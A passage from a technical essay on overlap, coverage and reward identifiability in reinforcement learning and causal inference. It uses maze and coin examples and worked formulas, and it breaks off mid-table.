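4. Apply the weighting method to each artificial data set and average the results. The difference between this average and the effect from step 2 is an estimate of the bias, most of which comes from poor overlap.

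The weakness is in the first step, where the outcome model has to extrapolate to fill the empty cells. If a model of the mazes attributed the whole reward to the dish, the simulation would measure bias relative to that wrong answer. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) describes the estimate of bias as optimistic. The estimate also depends on the estimation method and reflects other kinds of sparse data, so the paper recommends it mainly as a warning sign.

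Another check, from King and Zeng (2006), needs no model of the treatment or the outcome. It treats each person as a point in a space with one dimension per characteristic. The convex hull of a group is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all its points. According to *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), the check requires every treated person to lie inside the hull of the untreated, and vice versa. Researchers can then estimate each missing outcome by interpolating between people they observed rather than extrapolating. But a hull can contain large empty regions. If the cheese is always in one of a maze's four corners, the hull of its positions is the whole maze, even though the cheese is never in the middle. The check also becomes hard to pass with even a moderate number of characteristics.

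### What a hundred episodes are worth

In the example above, 100 of the 10,000 mazes separate the cheese from the corner. Suppose that half the mazes in deployment will do so. (The dish can wait, since no training maze separates it from the cheese.) We can make the training set resemble deployment by giving each maze a weight equal to its share of deployment divided by its share of training:

$$w = \frac{0.5}{0.01} = 50 \quad\text{for the 100 separating mazes,} \qquad w = \frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 0.505 \quad\text{for the other 9,900.}$$

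Each separating maze now counts as much as 99 of the others. The usual measure of what this costs is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{10{,}000^2}{100 \cdot 50^2 + 9{,}900 \cdot 0.505^2} \approx 396.$$

These 10,000 mazes would give about as precise an estimate of the agent's average return in deployment as 396 mazes drawn directly from deployment. This assumes that returns vary about equally in both kinds of maze. Hofstede objects to using the same formula in causal studies because researchers often have no reason to think that the weighted data and the target population vary equally.

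| Share of training mazes that separate the features | Number of such mazes | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5 | 3,600 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 396 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 40 |
| 0% | 0 | None | 10,000, according to the formula |

The last row is the most dangerous because the formula gives the full sample size even though no training maze separates the features. The weight for a maze that separates them would be 0.5 divided by zero, but the training set contains no such mazes. Every maze in the training set gets the same weight, 0.5, and the formula always gives the full sample size when the weights are equal. The only clue is that the weights average 0.5 instead of 1, because half of the deployment mazes have no counterpart in training. Hernán and Robins recommend checking the average for this kind of reason, but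 many analysts routinely rescale their weights to average 1, which removes the clue.

Only the 100 mazes that separate the cheese from the corner help show which one the reward comes from, so even 396 is too high a count for that question. One hundred may still be plenty. The reward has no random noise, so a single episode in which the mouse finds cheese outside the corner shows that cheese can earn a reward there. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that imperfect training may still stop at a policy that fails in all 100.

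### Coverage in logged data

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning face the same problem when they train a policy from a log of past decisions without trying anything new. They call their version of overlap coverage. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the log in which the decision-maker was in state $s$ and took action $a$, and let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share that a new policy $\pi$ would produce. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

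$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

A coefficient of 1 means that the policy would behave exactly as recorded in the log. A learner needs more data as the coefficient grows, and the coefficient is infinite if the policy would ever do something absent from the log. The weight of 50 in the mazes is the same kind of ratio, but for situations instead of actions. D'Amour and colleagues show that strict overlap also amounts to a limit on a ratio of probabilities, in their case the probability of given characteristics among treated people divided by the probability among untreated people.

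Whether a dataset has enough variation to estimate a policy's effect depends on the policy. The New Zealand survey in *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* followed people over six waves and recorded 62 characteristics at the start. Its data could support an estimate of what would happen if everyone stopped attending services, but not of what would happen if everyone began, because only 2–3% of those who did not attend began monthly attendance in any given year.

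Some offline methods have guarantees only if the log covers every policy they might consider. Others keep the new policy close to the logged decisions, or assign low values to actions with little data, and can work with a log that covers only one good policy. Both approaches address untried actions, but they usually assume that the agent will work in the environment that produced the log. A log might cover every action in every training maze and still contain no maze where the cheese is off the dish. To test for that, the auditor has to calculate $d^{\pi}$ for the deployment mazes.

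Coverage gets much worse over long sequences of decisions. Suppose doctors have an 80% chance of agreeing with a new policy at each of twenty decisions, independently of the others. They will follow it all the way through with $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, of their patients, which is about 44 people in a data set of 3,855. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) cites a real study with that many patients, which used reinforcement learning to find a treatment policy for sepsis. Its effective sample size was only a few dozen.

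Smit and colleagues reviewed 79 studies of treatments that change over time in intensive care, where doctors make many decisions about each patient. In 54 of the studies (68%), the researchers neither mentioned positivity nor reported checking it. In another five, they mentioned it but didn't report a check. The remaining 20 reported some kind of check, though 11 of these never named the assumption. The review assessed only what researchers reported, so it doesn't show how many of the 54 studies had a serious gap.

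Thirty-one of the studies used reinforcement learning, and these left causal assumptions unmentioned more often than the rest. Probably none of them checked positivity, because 20 of the 42 studies that used inverse probability weighting examined their weights, which accounts for all 20 checks in the review. The reinforcement learning studies also tended to have more patients, with a median of 9,782 against 1,498 for the others, but extra patients add little if their doctors did not follow the policy being evaluated. Nine of the 26 that used real patients evaluated the policy only by comparing how patients fared when their doctors' decisions were closer to it or further from it. Smit and colleagues advise against this method because it ignores the reasons for the doctors' decisions. If doctors depart from a policy mainly with their sickest patients, for example, the policy will look good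 even if it doesn't work.

### The objection from too many variables

Violations of positivity may be too common to explain much about why an agent learns the wrong goal. An agent that sees its surroundings through a 64-by-64 colour image receives 12,288 numbers at every step, and no training set contains more than a tiny fraction of their possible combinations. Positivity therefore fails for practically every agent of this kind, including those that learn the intended goal.

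The mathematics supports this objection. More variables make exchangeability more plausible, since fewer causes remain hidden, but as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes, they also make treatment more predictable, and so make overlap less plausible. D'Amour and colleagues calculate how demanding strict overlap becomes. In the simplest case, the treated and untreated groups are of equal size, and there are $p$ independent characteristics, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The average difference between the two groups' means can then be at most

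$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)} - 4}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, everyone has at least a 10% chance of each treatment. The groups can then differ by at most 0.84 standard deviations on average across ten characteristics, but by only 0.027 across 10,000. Many tiny differences, each harmless by itself, are together enough to identify who received the treatment. This is true at any sample size because the result concerns the population. The limit is looser when characteristics are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are.

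The objection is right about overlap in the full input, but that much overlap isn't necessary. D'Amour and colleagues discuss the prognostic score, a summary $r(L)$ of the characteristics that contains everything relevant to the outcome. Among people with the same $r(L)$, the other characteristics don't affect how they would fare with or without treatment, so an estimate requires overlap only in $r(L)$. In the mazes, if the floor's texture has no effect on the reward, it doesn't matter that most textures never occurred in training. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's latent positivity relies on the same idea.

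Random placement also helps. If the designers place the cheese at random, independently of everything else about the maze, the probability of finding cheese on a given square doesn't depend on the rest of the image. Overlap then holds whether there are 12,288 variables or one.

Nobody can tell the learner in advance which features are relevant to the reward. An auditor who leaves the corner off the list because only cheese matters is using knowledge of the intended goal, which the mouse has to learn from its data. The list must include every feature that could determine the reward, given the training data, and there is no general way to complete it. Random placement has a similar limit. It separates the cheese from the corner, and from the dish if the designers place that independently, but it doesn't separate the cheese from its yellow colour, which requires somebody to think of making cheese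 in another colour.

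## Working out what the data say about a reward

When an audit finds two features that always occur together, the data still determine part of the reward, and in simple cases we can calculate exactly which part.

In Langosco and colleagues' video game, the coin always lay at the far end of the level during training. Let $c$ be 1 if the agent reaches the coin in an episode and 0 if it doesn't, let $e$ be 1 if it reaches the end and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the reward for the episode is

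$$r = w_1 c + w_2 e.$$

The designers intend $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, but the learner has to estimate both weights from the training episodes.

### A tie makes the matrix singular

Suppose the agent reaches the coin, and therefore the end, in half of its episodes. The method of least squares picks the weights whose predictions have the smallest average squared error. To find them we solve

$$\begin{pmatrix} \overline{c^2} & \overline{ce} \\ \overline{ce} & \overline{e^2} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \overline{cr} \\ \overline{er} \end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{which here is}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

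A bar means an average over episodes. Both rows amount to the same equation, $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The matrix is singular because its determinant is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$, so the equations have no unique solution. The intended weights $(1, 0)$ fit, but so do $(0, 1)$ and $(3, -2)$. More episodes of the same kind would not determine the weights, because they would produce the same matrix.

The data therefore identify the sum $w_1 + w_2$ but not the difference $w_1 - w_2$. In levels like the training ones, the agent needs only the sum. But if the designers move the coin, and the agent has time to reach the coin or the end but not both, then going for the coin earns $w_1$ and going for the end earns $w_2$. The better choice depends on the sign of $w_1 - w_2$, and the data are compatible with either sign.

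Many learning methods still return a single answer because they favor small weights. Minimizing $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ gives each feature a weight of 0.5. But if the programmer had recorded reaching the end as 10 instead of 1, the same minimization would attribute 99% of the reward to reaching the end. The split depends on the units rather than on what the designers want.

### Features that occasionally separate

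Now suppose the agent sometimes reaches the coin without the end, and equally often the end without the coin. We also add a constant $b$, the intercept, for whatever every episode earns. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two features, the matrix to invert (after rescaling) is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\rho \\ -\rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

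The inverse exists whenever $\rho$ is below 1, so both weights are identified. In a simulator with an exact reward, one episode of each kind would be enough to calculate them. But if people score the episodes and their scores vary at random, the variance of each estimated weight is larger than it would be with uncorrelated features by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, called the variance inflation factor. The table shows each variance as a multiple of its value at zero correlation.

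| Correlation | Separating episodes per 1,000 | Variance of each weight | Variance of $w_1 - w_2$ | Variance of $w_1 + w_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 5.3 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | Not identified | Not identified | 0.50 |

The variance of the estimated difference grows by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$, about twice the factor for each weight, because only the separating episodes contain information about the difference. With 1,000 episodes, a correlation of 0.99 and scores with a standard deviation of 1 around the correct reward, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.89. The true difference is 1, so the estimate has the wrong sign about 13% of the time. With 10,000 episodes, the chance of a wrong sign falls to about 1 in 5,000.

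If a feature never varies in training, the data can't separate its weight from the intercept. Suppose the floor is grey in every training level, and add a term $w_3 g$ to the reward, where $g = 1$ for grey. Since $g$ is always 1, the data determine only $b + w_3$. The value of $w_3$ matters if the deployed agent can choose between a grey room and a blue one, but it may not matter if every floor in deployment is blue, since the change in colour then affects all of the agent's options equally.

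A constant feature can also hide an interaction. Perhaps coins earn a reward only on grey floors, which would add a term $w_4 c g$. In training, $cg$ always equals $c$, so the data determine only $w_1 + w_4$ and cannot show whether a coin on a blue floor is worth anything.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In these examples the learner observes the reward. Often it observes only someone's behavior and has to infer what reward they might be pursuing. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. A learner can use it to infer the intended goal from human demonstrations, and an observer can use it to infer a trained agent's goal.

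Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, $P_a$ the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ the same matrix for the observed policy. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

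$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The inverse matrix converts the rewards into values, meaning the total discounted reward from each state onwards. The inequality then requires that no other action lead, on average, to a state with a higher value.

For example, a mouse at a junction always turns left and stays in the room there, though it could turn right and stay in another room. The inequality then requires only that the left room's reward be at least as high as the right room's. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit, as do 1 and 0.9, or −2 and −5. So does a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Like the preference for small weights, this rule chooses among rewards that all fit the data.

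Amin and Singh distinguish representational from experimental unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability arises because multiplying every reward by two, or adding five to all of them, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. No experiment on a perfectly rational agent can distinguish these rewards from the originals, but there is no need to, since only the units differ. Experimental unidentifiability arises because the agent has not faced a choice that would reveal more about its preferences. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square $x$, but another square, $y$, might have a smaller reward. By building walls, the experimenter can show that the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4. With a discount factor of 0.8, choosing $y$ at exactly 4 steps over $x$ at exactly 11 would imply that $y$ is worth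 at least $0.8^7$, or about 21%, as much as $x$.

### Changes to the reward that leave the data the same

For several kinds of data, Skalse and colleagues list every change to the reward function that would leave the data the same, even if the data were unlimited. The least obvious is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

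$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole path, each potential is added at one step and subtracted at the next:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy gains or loses the same amount, which depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent may earn positive shaping rewards on individual steps around a loop but cannot increase its total by repeating the loop.

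The size of the ambiguity depends on the data:

| Unlimited data from one environment | Changes to the reward that leave these data the same |
| --- | --- |
| Total reward of every possible complete episode | Potential shaping with a potential of zero at the start; any change to transitions that the agent cannot reach |
| Paths taken by a noisily rational agent | Any potential shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average; any change to transitions that the agent cannot reach |
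| All the best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best, including scaling |
| Paths taken by an optimal agent | The same, plus many changes in places the agent never visits |

A noisily rational agent takes better actions more often but sometimes takes every action. It reveals more than a perfect one, because the frequencies of its actions show how strongly it prefers each. An agent that always turns left might prefer the left room slightly or enormously. If it turns left 73% of the time, and we know how noisy its choices are, we can calculate how much better it considers turning left. (Preference data can reveal strength in the same way.)

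### When the remaining ambiguity changes behaviour

More varied data from the same environment can remove the ambiguity about places the agent could reach but never visited. The ambiguity from potential shaping remains even if the agent visits every state and takes every action. The ambiguity from scaling also remains, unless the agent is noisily rational and we know how noisy its choices are, but it is harmless because scaling leaves the same policies optimal in every environment. Adding a constant to the reward for every step is also harmless if episodes never end, because it is potential shaping with the same potential everywhere. But if the mouse's episode ends when it eats the cheese, a large enough bonus for every step would make it avoid the cheese. Skalse and colleagues' definition of potential shaping excludes this case by requiring terminal states to have a potential of zero.

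Potential shaping can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose the left passage leads to a room with cheese, and eating the cheese earns 1 and ends the episode. Give the cheese room a potential of 1 and everywhere else a potential of 0, and record the reward for each action in each place:

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn left at the junction | 0 | $\gamma$ |
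| Turn right at the junction | 0 | 0 |
| Eat the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Wait in the cheese room | 0 | $-(1-\gamma)$ |

Both rewards make the mouse turn left and eat the cheese, and no amount of data from this maze can distinguish them. If the passages are swapped so that the right one leads to the cheese, the mouse should turn right under the true reward, but the shaped reward still favors turning left. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) warn about this kind of failure in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It would not happen if the shaped reward were given for arriving in the cheese room, whichever way the mouse turned. But many methods learn a reward for each state and action, which makes the learned reward depend on the layout of the training environment.

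Rewards that depend on where an action leads have a different problem. Suppose a chute drops the mouse into room A or room B with equal probability. The mouse's willingness to use the chute depends only on the average of the two rewards, so a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B is indistinguishable from 0 for A and 1 for B. If a new chute leads to room A 90% of the time, its average reward is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any expected rewards assigned to the actions whose outcome probabilities differ between training and deployment, some reward function produces exactly those values in deployment and is still indistinguishable from the true one in training.

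The theorem holds for any difference in probabilities, but a small difference may require enormous rewards. If we know that the rewards in both rooms are between 0 and 1, changing the chute from 50% to 51% changes its expected reward by at most 0.01. Knowing the range of the rewards can therefore let us tell that a small change in the environment is safe, even though the reward function remains unidentified.

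### Which environments identify a reward

If the mouse turns right after we swap the passages, it was not being rewarded for turning left, which rules out the shaped reward in the example. Varying the environment's dynamics, meaning where each action leads, can remove ambiguity that remains even when the data fully cover one environment.

Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can choose any dynamics. The agent is perfectly rational, its reward depends only on the state, and the experimenter sees its whole policy in each environment. The experimenter then proceeds in two stages:

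1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in one state of a pair or switch to the other. One environment can contain all the pairs at once. Repeat with the preferred states, as in a knockout tournament, until one best state remains, and find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, let the agent either stay or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. Adjust $\alpha$ after each answer, halving the range each time, to find the probability at which the agent is indifferent.

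The number of environments needed grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the precision. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven for the gambles. This identifies the reward up to scaling and an added constant, unless the agent is indifferent between all states.

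Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried a hundred random mazes one at a time, using the standard method with various settings. Even with the best maze and setting, the estimated reward of some square was wrong by more than 5. They also proved that an experimenter who always picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions needs more mazes than the best possible strategy by only a logarithmic factor.

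Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two environments can be enough if the agent is noisy in a known way. Their agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, with a known weight $\lambda$, so it takes every action with some probability. They also assume that we know its policy, its discount factor and the environment's dynamics. In a single environment, any function $v$ that assigns a value to each state is compatible with the agent's policy $\pi$, because the reward

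$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

would produce exactly that policy. Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. In a maze with 49 squares and five actions, there are 245 unknown rewards. The policy provides only 196 independent numbers, since the five probabilities at each square must sum to 1, so 49 remain free. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), which credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) alongside Cao and colleagues for the result, economists had reached it two decades earlier.

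A second environment with the same reward provides another equation for each square and action. Eliminating the reward leaves 245 equations for 98 unknown values, 49 in each environment. If these equations determine the values in at least one environment up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant. The second environment can differ in its dynamics or only in the agent's discount factor, which changes how the agent weighs immediate against future rewards. But the difference has to affect the agent's choices. For example, if the agent's actions don't affect where it goes next, changing the discount factor adds no information about the reward.

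Cao and colleagues note that the estimates become unstable if the equations are close to singular. Two almost identical environments cause the same problem as two features with a correlation of 0.99. In theory the environments identify the reward, but small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the estimated reward.

One environment can be enough if we know that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for the case where each action has only one possible outcome. Call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if chains of such links connect all the states. The condition fails for a mouse that must move one square at every step. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, the mouse alternates between black and white, so adding 1 to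 the reward of every black square and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from every white one would not affect its behaviour. If the mouse can also stay where it is, the condition holds.

Some uses do not require identifying the reward. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a result that a reward learned across environments with sufficiently independent dynamics is guaranteed to transfer to new ones, even if it is not fully identified.

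### Agents of unknown rationality

These results all assume that we know how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. We observe only the policy $p(R)$. Any reward is consistent with any policy, because some planner returns that policy whatever the reward is.

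For any planner $p$, define the opposite planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

A mouse that wants cheese and is good at getting it behaves exactly like one that hates cheese and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. This is true in every maze, so observing the mouse in more environments does not show whether it wants cheese or hates it.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't identify the reward either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Negating both the planner and the reward makes the program only slightly longer. Some useless explanations are even simpler than the reasonable one, such as one in which the agent has no preferences and just follows its policy. An explanation that separates a person's wishes from their mistakes contains more information than the policy does, so it tends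 to be longer. The argument is not fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and the reasonable explanation could be the shortest in a contrived language.

Someone who only wants to predict the mouse's behaviour can use either explanation, because both imply the same behaviour everywhere. But a machine built to help the mouse has to know whether to bring the cheese or remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such a machine needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot be learned from observation. People make such assumptions when they judge one another to be irrational, and they often agree in these judgements.

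Most methods assume that people act optimally, apart from some random noise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this assumption will always be wrong to some degree. For example, most methods assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate falls as the delay grows, describes people better. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them.

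### Demonstrations with partial coverage

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how much we can infer about a reward when demonstrations cover only some situations. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is noisily rational, with a known amount of noise. For each environment, they calculate a matrix that measures how much the expert's policy would change if the weights changed in a given direction. If changing the weights in some direction would not change the policy at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment can fully determine the weights. The direction $(1, -1)$ has this property in the coin example.

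They use this matrix to choose the environments in which the expert should demonstrate. After $N$ demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors, the loss from using the learned reward in a new environment is at most about

$$\frac{K}{N} + B^2 g_\perp,$$

up to constant factors. Here $K$ depends on the features and the environments, $B$ limits the size of the weights, and $g_\perp$ measures how much the best policy in the new environment depends on directions that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations reduce only the first term. To reduce the second, the experimenter has to make different environments available.

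In one experiment, Villin and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations from up to ten small, randomly generated environments. They then tested the learned reward in 1,000 new ones and recorded the worst loss:

| How the researchers collected demonstrations | Training environments about equally different | Some similar, some very different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All in one environment | 0.18 | 0.24 |
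| In each environment in turn | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| In the most informative environments | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Using several environments mattered most when they all differed about equally, and in that case choosing them carefully added little. Careful choice mattered more when some environments were similar and others were very different. In a separate test with 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations in chosen mazes were as good as 100 demonstrations spread evenly.

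The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. If the expert wanders at random through an open maze, we can infer that no reachable square is better than another, although such mazes would be useless to an agent that learns from reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the demonstrators are imperfect, but that we know an upper limit on how far each falls short of the best possible result. This is the kind of assumption about the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann consider necessary. For each demonstrator, the method finds every reward function under which the shortfall is within the limit. It then keeps the reward functions that meet this condition for all the demonstrators.

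A new demonstrator who behaves differently from the earlier ones can narrow the set of possible rewards. Suppose the earlier demonstrators used 100 combinations of state and action. A reward function that gives equal value to each of these, and zero to everything else, makes all the earlier demonstrators look perfect. The method scales every reward function so that its values sum to 1, so this one assigns 0.01 to each combination. If the new demonstrator spends 20% of the time on other combinations, it falls short of the best possible score under this reward by $0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.002$. If we know that its shortfall under the true reward is less than 0.002, we can rule this reward out.

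Kim and colleagues tested the method in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured error as how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators grew from one to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, although no individual demonstrator improved. A standard method that fits one noisily rational model to all the demonstrations barely reduced the error, from 0.564 to 0.550. They also trained a small language model on demonstrators who each knew one of five arithmetic tools. The trained model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Both experiments suggest that several narrow demonstrators can together reveal much of a reward, provided the assumed limits on their errors are right.

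Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider learning from drivers on a test track in order to drive on city streets. To choose one reward among those that fit, they assume that the average reward in each state, under some reference policy, is known. In the cheese example, knowing that the reward for waiting is zero everywhere would be enough. The shaped reward for waiting in the cheese room is $-(1-\gamma)$, so this assumption rules it out. But if the mouse enjoys waiting there, the assumption would select the wrong reward.

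They compare two ways of using the demonstrations. One estimates the reward first and then finds the best policy for the city. The other does both together, which makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the estimated reward. But the guarantee for the joint method holds only if the test-track data cover every situation that the best city policy would encounter. They measure coverage as a ratio of frequencies, like the concentrability coefficient.

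In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note that earlier work on estimating the set of compatible rewards from fixed demonstrations also assumes a limit on such ratios. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes an alternative, which is to estimate two other sets, one inside the set of compatible rewards and one containing it. These are the tightest inner and outer bounds that anyone can learn from the demonstrations.

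## Setting bounds on behaviour outside the data

Even when data don't determine a quantity, they often limit its possible values. In the hospital whose doctors operated on every critical patient, the death rate without transplants had to be between 0.1 and 0.7, whatever would have happened to the critical patients. Similar reasoning can limit what an agent might do in an environment where nobody has seen it act.

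### Filling in the missing outcomes

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the method, which he introduced around 1990. Replace every missing outcome with the lowest value it could have, and then with the highest. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the average outcome when everyone receives treatment $a$ satisfies

$$E[Y \mid A=a]\,P(A=a) \;\le\; E[Y^{a}] \;\le\; E[Y \mid A=a]\,P(A=a) + P(A \ne a).$$

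The width of this range is $P(A \ne a)$, the share of people who did not receive the treatment. Without further assumptions, no narrower range is justified.

The original hospital data had no empty cells, but the analysis assumed exchangeability. Suppose we drop that assumption, because the doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for their decisions. Of the 13 transplant patients, 7 died, as did 3 of the 7 others.

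| Policy | Missing outcomes | Lowest death rate | Highest death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transplants for everyone | 7 | 7/20 = 0.35 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| Transplants for nobody | 13 | 3/20 = 0.15 | 16/20 = 0.80 |

The effect of transplants on the death rate is therefore between $0.35 - 0.80 = -0.45$ and $0.70 - 0.15 = 0.55$. This range has a width of 1, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows that the same is true for any data on two treatments with outcomes between 0 and 1. The range always includes zero, because each patient's missing outcome could be the same as the recorded one, so these bounds alone can never show that a treatment helps. The statistician William Cochran considered a similar approach for surveys with missing answers, but later decided that the bounds were too wide to be useful.

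The method also requires a known limit on the outcomes, because if a single missing outcome could be arbitrarily bad, so could the average. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in testing. As with the missing combinations in the mazes, if 10,000 independent tests produce no failures, the probability of failure is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. If the worst failure costs a million dollars, the expected cost is then below $300 per use. Without a limit on the cost of a failure, the expected cost has no limit either, because a failure too rare to show up in testing could be arbitrarily expensive.

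Narrower bounds require assumptions. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records, taken separately, put the probability of survival under some treatment between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If we assume that the probability is the same for all three groups of patients, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6, where all three ranges overlap. The first clinician's range is the narrowest, but leaving it out would not change this result.

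The result is only as believable as the assumption that the groups are alike. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He objects to the common practice of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, because he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

### Predicting an agent's choice

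Bellot and colleagues use bounds of this kind to work out how much an observer can say about their medical system's choice between treatments A and B once a second drug holds blood pressure at a fixed level, $z$. They assume the following:

- The system behaves as if it had a causal model of its environment, in which each variable depends on other variables and on hidden factors.
- The model is grounded, meaning that it correctly predicts the results of each treatment in the training environment.
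- The system chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility according to its model. The utility is a number between 0 and 1 that the observer can also see, in this case whether the patient has a good outcome.
- The system knows that the second drug will hold blood pressure at $z$.

The observer has unlimited data on both treatments from the training environment but cannot inspect the model, so they must consider every model that fits the data. For each one, the preference gap is the expected utility of B minus that of A in the new environment. If the gap is positive under every such model, the observer can rule out A. If it is negative under every such model, they can rule out B. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. With two treatments, the two definitions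 are equivalent.

The missing outcomes here are those that patients with other blood pressures would have had at $z$. Suppose the system has no other information about the patient. Let $P_a(z)$ be the share of training patients with blood pressure $z$ under treatment $a$, and $E_a[Y \mid z]$ their average outcome. The observer can rule out treatment $a^*$ if and only if, for some other treatment $a$,

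$$P_a(z)\,E_a[Y \mid z] \;>\; P_{a^*}(z)\,E_{a^*}[Y \mid z] + 1 - P_{a^*}(z).$$

The left side is the lowest possible expected utility of $a$, and the right side is the highest possible expected utility of $a^*$. In the example, 40% of the training patients have blood pressure $z$ under either treatment.

| Treatment | Good outcomes among patients at $z$ | Lowest expected utility with everyone at $z$ | Highest expected utility with everyone at $z$ |
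| --- | --- | --- | --- |
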